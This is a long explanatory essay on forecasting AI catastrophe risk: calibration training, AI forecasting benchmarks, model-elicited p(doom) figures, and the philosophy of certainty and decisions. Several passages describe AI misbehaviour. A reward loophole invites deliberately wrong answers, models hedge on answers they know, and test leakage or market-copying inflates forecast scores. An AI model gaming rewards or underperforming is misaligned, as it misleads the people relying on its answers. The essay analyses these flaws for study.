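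A logarithmic penalty would give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook that presents the Brier method as a drop-in replacement for the standard reward, attributes this loophole to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit. The penalty's weight also matters, since tripling the Brier penalty would create a similar loophole.

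Damani and colleagues tried their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so doubt was often justified. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, sorted by confidence.

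| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model to rate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The standard reward produced extreme overconfidence. A model that is right 63% of the time but always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37, which is the figure in the table. The trained model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

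The improvement in resolution was much smaller. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 62.1% as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 under the standard reward, so most of its improvement could have come from learning its average accuracy. Its calibration was also much worse on other subjects, where its confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. That was about half the error of the model trained with the standard reward, but still large for anyone hoping to use such a model on a completely new question.

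### Hedging on everything

A model trained to say "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Less extreme cases of excessive caution are harder to notice. At a confidence threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 85% chance of being right should decline to answer. That may be correct for a question about drug doses, but for most purposes it withholds many right answers.

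A model can also say it doesn't know something it can answer correctly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named the type of coal that is brown and fibrous (lignite), but said it didn't know when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the question. In another example, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when the question began with that phrase. After training designed to make the two responses consistent, the model answered both versions of the first question and declined both versions of the second. These two chosen examples don't show how common either fault is, but they show that whether a model says "I don't know" can depend on the wording of the question.

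Training people can have the same effect, since Kelly and Mandel's analysts became less confident even where they were already underconfident. Counting only a model's false statements would miss this problem, so a fair test also has to count the right answers it withheld or gave with too little confidence.

### Practising on the future

Developers can apply the same scoring to questions about future events. Here the model only states a probability and doesn't choose between answers, so the reward can simply be the Brier score with its sign reversed.

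The Brier score gives the model little incentive to get small probabilities right. If an event has a 0.5% chance and the model says 5%, its expected penalty rises by only 0.002. Saying 60% when the true chance is 80% adds 0.04, about twenty times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the 60% forecast adds less than three times as much as the 5% forecast. The logarithmic score has a loophole that makes it dangerous for ordinary questions, but the loophole disappears here because the model can't pick which event to forecast. A developer who cared about AI catastrophe would therefore have good reason to use the logarithmic score, though the model would still need a very large number of questions about rare events.

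Developers also test their systems on past events, because waiting for new ones is slow. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes companies giving their systems snapshots of old data, changing the instructions, and rerunning the same questions to see which version would have forecast best. Human forecasters can't be retested this way because they remember the outcome.

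A system tested on past questions may have already seen the answers. If a search engine puts the wrong date on an article, it may show the system a report of the event it is supposed to predict. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses one system that scored 0.108 on past questions, compared with the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of search results. A system could gain this entire 0.003 advantage by learning the answers to about 3% of the questions.

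The review also mentions a system that beat the human crowd only after a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which adjusts new forecasts using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. Nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The reviewers concluded that claims that AI systems match superforecasters had not yet been tested well enough to rule out leaks or luck.

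### Parity with superforecasters

Live tests avoid most of the leakage problem, because nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the main live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

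In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the corresponding figures were between 14% and 16%. This doesn't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and the institute says only that the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for AI.

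On the data questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in FRI's preliminary results. The top three came from a company called Torchcast. They combined commercial models with ones Torchcast had trained itself, so we can't tell from their lead how much the training contributed.

The human forecasts in this comparison came from thirty-nine superforecasters, who made them once, in July 2024. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so FRI compares them by adjusting scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells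 superforecasters' predictions, but FRI accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, entrants see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) calculated that a system that submitted that price unchanged would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than the copier. FRI's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

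Those baseline models have no search tools, so their results understate what the best systems can do without seeing a market price, but they still show how much of a model's apparent skill can come from other people's forecasts. There is no comparable market price for AI catastrophe by 2100. A model can just as easily copy published surveys and famous people's estimates, though, and no result will show whether the copying helped.

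AI systems have also done well in other live tests. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth. They competed against people on the same questions at the same time, so the complaint about the old human forecasts does not apply. However, one season is a small sample, and the questions all resolved within months.

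Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses how far this success might extend to other kinds of question. When FRI tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. A government would want conditional forecasts when choosing between policies. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems) that year, which the essay counts among their failures. Some experts attribute all these misses to a single mistake about the speed of progress, which need not happen again. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate works badly for AI.

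Telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't seem to correct for this. FRI's experts told the essay's author that the model then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply. If models underestimate how fast AI will improve, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by a given date are probably affected, but it's hard to know by how much.

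### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI ability, with at most one per model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each answer on the dashboard is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

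The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians from 10 September. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The figure of 6% by 2050 is three times the median of FRI's expert panel. The models and the experts hardly differ about other dangers, however. Subtracting AI catastrophes from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

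The models' forecasts also differ in timing. Their medians imply a risk of AI catastrophe of about 0.11% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. The expert panel's medians imply no such peak, but the medians of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament do.

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a mean of 5.25%. The middle two averaged 6%, so both were between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore gave similar figures, and Opus 5 was well below them.

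With so few models, replacing one can change the result a lot. If the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, replacing the model that forecast 7% with one that forecast 3% would lower the median from 6% to 4%. The published number fell soon after the launch. In a column of 23 September, Harford gave AIRO's estimate for 2050 as less than 5%. He didn't say whether the models, their forecasts or the news had changed, so a reader can't tell whether the outlook had improved.

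AIRO also links the risk to the pace of AI progress. Each model forecasts the best score that any AI will have on the ability index in six months, then forecasts the risk of catastrophe if progress is faster than it predicted. When the assumed score was at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk before 2030 rose from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

FRI defends the project partly by citing the ForecastBench results. It can also ask models for far more forecasts than people would have the patience to make, and update them whenever the news changes. Harford adds that AIRO covers smaller disasters, which people can observe and which might provide evidence about larger ones. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If the models were badly wrong about such events, readers would have good reason to distrust their other forecasts.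 Accurate forecasts would be harder to interpret, because people who agree about small disasters often disagree about very large ones, as the superforecasters and AI experts did.

### One question for 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked many more models a simpler question. On 6 November 2026 he sent 241 models from 33 developers the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the probability, and the most likely cause. He ran every version five times, which cost about $35 in total.

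The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models had answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the models' answers.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those that cost $16. Price is a rough guide to ability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but expensive models also differ in how their developers trained them. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together.

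Many of the models let users choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Kauk found that this setting barely changed the average estimate but did change the range around it. Compared with the medium setting, the top of the range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. With longer reasoning, models apparently covered more ways their estimates could be wrong, mostly by being too low. As with any forecast of a single event, nobody can check whether these ranges are well calibrated.

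Single answers were also noisy. Nearly half of the variation between them came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting. Kauk averaged the five runs, which reduced the share of variation due to chance to about 15%. A p(doom) posted online after asking a chatbot once still includes all of the variation between runs.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The models' agreement on about 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the risk separately. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the 2023 survey and articles about it, and their developers trained them in similar ways to discuss sensitive subjects. In 18% of the answers, the explanation referred to experts, researchers, surveys or forecasters. Kauk therefore thinks that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements,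 and that they may present a consensus about AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then averaging them is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is only 0.1. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, since measuring it would require knowing the models' errors, but models that learned from the same articles could easily have a high one. The same problem applies to AIRO on a smaller scale, because its four models came from two companies.

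Close agreement between models can be a symptom of shared errors. Averaging removes the errors that differ between models but leaves the ones they share, which don't show up as disagreement. The researchers' wide range at least shows readers that people have reached very different conclusions. Readers who saw only the models' range of 3.5% to 15.8% might think the question was much closer to being settled.

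Kauk also considers the possibility that models have begun to understand their own abilities and base their estimates partly on that. This could explain why more expensive models give higher estimates, but there are several more ordinary explanations. He suggests training models on data without any published estimates of AI risk to see whether they still give similar answers. If they did, it would be much harder to argue that they were only repeating surveys.

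### 6% and 10% answer different questions

AIRO's 6% and Kauk's 10% differ in nearly every respect that affects a forecast, so they aren't comparable measurements of the same risk.

| | AIRO, September 2026 | Kauk, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Deadline | 2050 (and several others) | None |
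| Models | Four of the most capable | 241 of widely varying ability |
| Information | Intended to reflect the latest news | No web access |
| Median | 6% | 10.0% |

AIRO's figure includes disasters from which humanity recovers, while Kauk's includes everything that might happen after 2050 and a permanent loss of control without mass deaths. AIRO has a separate question about disempowerment.

A single model could consistently give both AIRO's figure for 2100, 12.3%, and Kauk's lower figure with no deadline, because the two forecasts cover different outcomes. For example, it could assign a 12% chance to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a one-in-three chance that such a disaster would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. That would contribute 4% to its answer to Kauk's question. Adding 3% for a permanent loss of control without mass deaths, and 3% for anything after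 2100, would bring that answer to 10%.

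## Reasons never to be certain

Nobody can yet check whether the language models' 6% or 10% is accurate, but neither figure expresses certainty. In the 2022 tournament, however, seven participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, and Yampolskiy's p(doom) is above 99%. Philosophers and statisticians have several arguments against being so sure about a matter of fact. Some rule out only 0% and 100%, but others also count against an estimate of one in a million.

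### Fallibilism

Fallibilism is the view that any belief about a matter of fact might turn out to be wrong. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) associates it most closely with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, Peirce argues that all reasoning about the world generalizes from a sample, and that the cases outside the sample may be utterly unlike those in it. All experience of AI, for example, comes from systems built so far, and later ones may behave differently.

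Peirce then considers other sources of certainty. Revelation fails because nobody can be sure that a message is inspired or that people have copied it correctly. One printed Bible, for example, left the word "not" out of a commandment. Principles that seem true before any experience have often turned out to be false, and accepting them unchecked would block further inquiry. Direct experience contains no error, but only because it doesn't assert anything. As soon as people describe an experience, they rely on memory.

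Peirce was more cautious about doubting arithmetic, because people invented the number system and may be able to know their own inventions. But he asked his audience to suppose that he was a hypnotist who had made them believe that twice two is four, and whether they would then bet a fortune against one cent that it is. If someone betting $1 million had a one in ten million chance of being deluded, they would lose an average of 10 cents per bet for a chance to win one cent. Peirce thought no scientific truth deserved odds longer than about a trillion to one.

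Peirce opposed almost every form of scepticism, according to *The Importance of Being Earnest*, a study of his fallibilism. He accepted that people can usually count correctly, and his odds of a million million to one are close enough to certainty for almost any purpose. Fallibilism therefore rules out the seven estimates of zero in the tournament but allows an estimate of one in a million.

### Cromwell's rule

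The statistician Dennis Lindley gave a mathematical reason to avoid 0% and 100%. It comes from Bayes' theorem, which describes how a person with consistent credences revises them when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds, the theorem is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose researchers make a series of independent findings, each ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who began at one in a million would reach 50% after six findings and 99% after eight. Someone who began at zero would stay there, because zero multiplied by any number is zero, and someone who began at 100% would be just as stuck. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite at 0% and 100%. Each finding adds or subtracts a finite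 amount, so no number of findings can move anyone to or from certainty.

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed that nobody should give a probability of zero to any possible value of an unknown quantity. He called it unreasonably rigid to "fly in the face of all evidence" by doing so. He named the rule Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland, which Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* quotes as "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley exempted logic, since a long and accurate calculation can settle the millionth digit of π. Some people would extend the rule to logic, as Arbital notes, presumably because people make mistakes in proofs.

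An assumption can also give a possibility zero probability without the forecaster noticing. In one of Lindley's examples, a scientist is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones is as random as tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, she still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one. If she allows for a biased coin, she can learn from the run of zeros. But she still learns nothing useful from a sequence that alternates perfectly, because she has given zero probability to each digit depending on the one before. A forecaster of AI risk could make the same mistake by allowing a 5% chance of catastrophe while assuming that AI progress can never speed up. Lindley advises working with a simple model but being ready to abandon it when the data don't seem to fit.

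The rule also makes agreement possible. Lindley says that two people who both follow it will eventually agree if they see enough suitable data, whereas no experiment can settle a dispute in which one side is certain. But even a credence of one in 10<sup>30</sup> satisfies the rule, and raising it to 50% would take thirty of the tenfold findings.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A more demanding argument comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When a scientific report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. Readers need a probability that doesn't assume this. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

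P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose someone argues that a risk is one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.0001% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.05%, which is about 500 times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If more careful work on the same argument lowered the estimate to one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 0.05%.

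Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. The rate, estimated with a statistical model, would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

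The main examples come from particle physics, where some people feared that colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety argument for a collider at Brookhaven in New York put the risk below two in a billion per year, after about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times that risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, although the chance of a mistake in the physics must be enormously greater.

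The Brookhaven argument did have a flaw. It took the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that. Two researchers spotted this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still reach a roughly correct conclusion, so the risk may be very small even if the argument for safety is flawed.

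That quantity, P(X | not A), is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the risk given a flaw were 0.01% in the earlier example instead of 5%, the total would be only two in a million. A sensible value is the risk the reader would estimate without the argument. For AI, a sceptic might use the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. If an argument for a one-in-a-million risk had a 10% chance of being flawed, the sceptic's overall estimate would then be about 0.04%, nearly 400 times the argument's figure.

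The formula applies to a probability that doesn't yet allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. Thorstad's 0.00002% may already include such an allowance, and correcting it again would count the same doubt twice. But the allowance would have to be tiny. If the risk would be 0.4% if his reasoning were wrong, then his estimate leaves at most a one in 20,000 chance that it is wrong.

The same formula lowers near-certain forecasts of doom. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% risk of doom but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 92%. The chance of survival rises from 0.1% to about 8%, an eighty-fold increase. Estimates in the middle of the range change much less. If an argument for a 10% risk had the same 10% chance of a flaw, and the risk given a flaw were 5%, the overall risk would be 9.5%.

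Independent arguments reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that if they could, dense stars would have disappeared long ago. Arguments about AI are often less independent. For example, much of Anthropic's case for a "low" risk relies on the same claim, that its models can't deceive their testers.

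Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong. They consider a case where the argument, if right, would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. They calculate that someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Disagreement among equals

People who have read the same arguments about AI still reach very different probabilities, and this disagreement may itself be a reason for doubt. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, asks how someone should respond to disagreement with an "epistemic peer", a person equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. In his example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. In past disagreements, they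 have been right equally often. Christensen thinks both should now give the two answers about the same credence.

Christensen says the same about forecasts. If two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data and give a 55% and a 45% chance of rain, each should move towards the other. Neither can reasonably cite their own figure as evidence that the other made a mistake, because the figure is what they disagree about. Christensen's rule is to use grounds independent of one's own reasoning about the question to judge who has probably gone wrong.

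Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar position, the "equal weight view", by showing what follows from rejecting it. Two friends judge a long series of horse races, and each initially thinks the other is equally good at it. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and would conclude that she is the better judge. But she has never checked a result, and the disagreements alone can't show which of them is better.

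In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose two peers have credences of 80% and 20%, and their shared evidence supports 20%. If they split the difference, both move to 50%, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who reasoned badly. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one peer's credence is 70% and the other's is 90%. On the equal weight view, 80% becomes the reasonable credence for both once they split the difference, although both misread the evidence.

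Kelly instead counts both the original evidence and the fact that other people read it differently. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if a colleague rejects it, but doesn't have to give both sides equal odds. If enough colleagues independently reject the proof, their opinions outweigh it. This seems the better view, but it is harder to apply, because the person who misread the evidence usually feels as sure as the person who read it correctly. Neither can safely assume that Kelly's exception applies to them.

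As Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, the equal weight view also requires anyone who accepts it to become less confident in it, because some philosophers reject it. Christensen joked in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in his view than the view allows.

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should set aside their own reasoning and defer to experts or to people in general. He thinks an outsider can sometimes tell that an institution is making a mistake, especially when the people in charge have little incentive to correct it. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he judged too tight based on economists' arguments. This is a reasonable objection to automatic deference, since a person still needs judgement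 to decide whom to defer to. But it doesn't justify ignoring peers, because people who are wrong about an institution's mistakes can be just as convinced by their own arguments as people who are right.

### Who is a peer on AI risk?

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up every controversial opinion, because in disputes that involve many related questions, people rarely count their opponents as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

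The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk similarly disagreed about related questions, including how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Each side could use Elga's reasoning to deny that the other's members were its peers. Elga accepts that someone who thinks a friend is wrong often enough about related questions should become more confident when the friend disagrees. If both sides reasoned this way, a debate could leave them further apart even if it produced no new evidence about AI.

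A fairer test would use evidence that both sides accept, such as forecasting records. The tournament's results so far don't show that everyone involved is a peer, but they give neither the superforecasters nor the experts a strong independent reason to dismiss the other group.

Finding the other side's number absurd isn't enough reason to dismiss it either. Christensen describes a friend who calculates each share of a restaurant bill as $450, which is more than the whole bill. One can discount her answer because comparing a share with the total is a much more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and she evidently hasn't made it. Neither side has an equally simple check for AI risk. Elga adds that if two people find each other's answers equally insane, and each has been wrong about equally often in such cases, they should again give both answers equal weight.

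Even people who accept one another as peers have to decide how to find a midpoint between their forecasts. For the adversarial collaboration's final medians of 20% and 0.12%, the ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7%. Elga says that the equal weight view doesn't in general require people to average their probabilities, so it doesn't determine which method to use. With either method, both groups would have had to move much further than they did.

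Kelly's point about large numbers of peers also assumes that they reached their opinions independently, which is doubtful for AI forecasters who share sources and social circles.

### The weight of evidence

Two people can assign the same probability to a claim even though one has studied thousands of similar cases and the other is guessing. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a claim's probability from its weight, the amount of relevant evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way.

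The philosopher James Joyce connects the weight of evidence with resilience, which is how little a credence changes as new information arrives. In an invented example, one forecaster has seen an event happen in 100 of 1,000 similar cases. Another has only a rough guess of 10%, which she treats as if she had seen the event happen in one of ten cases. Both use the observed proportion as their credence for the next case.

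| Basis for the estimate | At first | After one more event | After five more events in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess worth 10 cases | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 1,000 observed cases | 10% | 10.1% | 10.4% |

Most estimates of AI risk are closer to guesses than to measurements. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, changed with his mood, without any new evidence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". People outside may take it for something like an aircraft's measured failure rate.

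A forecaster can show how resilient an estimate is by saying what it would become after particular discoveries, as participants in the adversarial collaboration did. But resilience alone doesn't prove that an estimate has much evidence behind it, because a forecaster who refuses to learn from new evidence will also have a stable estimate.

### A range of probabilities

Joyce argues that weak evidence should sometimes lead people to have an imprecise credence, which is better represented by a set or range of probabilities than by a single number. He reasons that a credence should be no more definite than the evidence for it. If a coin is biased to an unknown degree, for example, a person could give heads 50% because nothing favours either side, but that is also the right credence for a coin known to be fair. A credence of 50% could therefore mean either that the person knows the chances are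 equal or that they don't know what the chances are.

Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias can try to keep precise probabilities by spreading credence evenly over the possible biases. Joyce objects that this commits them to exact probabilities for things they know nothing about, such as whether the coin will land heads between 17 and 32 times in the next hundred tosses. He holds that people shouldn't assign exact probabilities when the evidence is too incomplete or ambiguous to support them.

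Spreading credence evenly can also give different answers depending on the scale. Suppose all we know about a risk is that it lies between 0.01% and 10%. If we treat intervals of equal width as equally likely, the average is about 5%. If we instead treat every tenfold range as equally likely, so that 0.01–0.1% gets as much credence as 1–10%, the average is about 1.4%. Both methods seem like fair ways to represent ignorance, but the first average is more than three times the second.

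A person with an imprecise credence can still learn, by applying Bayes' theorem to every probability in the range. If the range is 1% to 20%, evidence that is four times as likely if the catastrophe will happen as if it won't moves the range to about 4% to 50%. Christensen mentions that sets of probabilities also answer a common worry about rationality, because weak evidence could determine one correct range even if it doesn't determine one correct number.

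A range of probabilities that is too wide prevents learning. Suppose someone's range includes every probability above 0% and below 100%. Any amount of evidence will raise some of these probabilities close to 100%, but others will be so small that they stay close to 0%. The range therefore never narrows, even though each probability in it satisfies Cromwell's rule. Someone who says the risk from AI could be anything has to exclude at least some extreme values before evidence can narrow the range.

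Lindley would have objected to giving a range instead of a single probability. He thought that people are never completely ignorant, because anyone who understands the words of a question knows something relevant. He also thought they should work at finding a probability as scientists work at a difficult measurement. This is a good reason to try to narrow a range, but it doesn't show that the effort will always produce one number. Ranges also make it harder to decide what to do.

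### What doubt does not justify

None of these arguments supports moving every estimate to 50%. The flawed-argument formula moves an estimate towards the risk one would expect without the argument, which may be far below 50%. Moving towards one's peers leads to 50% only if their estimates happen to centre on 50%. Using 50% for everything also produces absurd results. For example, giving extinction a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100 implies no risk between those dates.

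Doubt is no reason to treat an unknown risk as zero either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who, without large statistical trials to support their fears, tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. It argues that people managing risks often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. Someone who rejects all estimates of AI risk as unscientific and then acts as if the risk were zero is still relying on an estimate, one that breaks Cromwell's rule.

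Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. There is no plausible way for it to do so, they say, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

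An unsolved problem doesn't make disaster certain either. According to Axios, Hubinger says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That is a serious reason for concern, but a catastrophe would also require that someone builds superintelligence before a solution exists and that the resulting loss of control is disastrous. Hubinger, whose estimate is more than 10%, doesn't treat the missing plan as proof that catastrophe will happen.

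## When doubt stops helping a decision

People will probably never be certain how dangerous AI is, so those who decide what to do about it must do so while still in doubt. Doubt helps them if it leads them to evidence that could change their choice, but after that it only delays the decision.

Suppose a precaution costs 5 and removes the risk of losing 100. If the probability of the loss is p, doing nothing costs 100p on average, so the precaution is worth buying whenever p is above 5%.

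That threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, so it depends on values as well as forecasts. Someone who put the loss at 40 would have a threshold of 12.5%. With the original loss estimate, a precaution that removed only half the risk would have a threshold of 10%. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecasts may choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently.

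### Disagreements that change nothing

Arguing about a probability can't improve a decision if every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold for acting. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The two groups would therefore disagree about a precaution worth taking only if the probability is above 5%. But both would take a precaution with a threshold of 1% and refuse one with a threshold of 20%, so they would have no reason to debate the probability for those two decisions.

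The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Two forecasters who put the risk at 6% and 90% agree about what to do, while two who put it at 4% and 6% don't. Even so, the second disagreement matters little, because a wrong choice near the threshold does little harm. If the risk is really 6%, the average loss is only 1 higher without the precaution than with it.

### What it is worth to learn the truth

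Doubt matters most when plausible estimates fall far above and far below the threshold for acting, as they might if the risk were equally likely to be 1% or 20%.

| Choice | Cost if the risk is 1% | Cost if the risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 20 | 10.5 |
| Act now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learn which it is, then decide | 1 | 5 | 3, plus the cost of delay |

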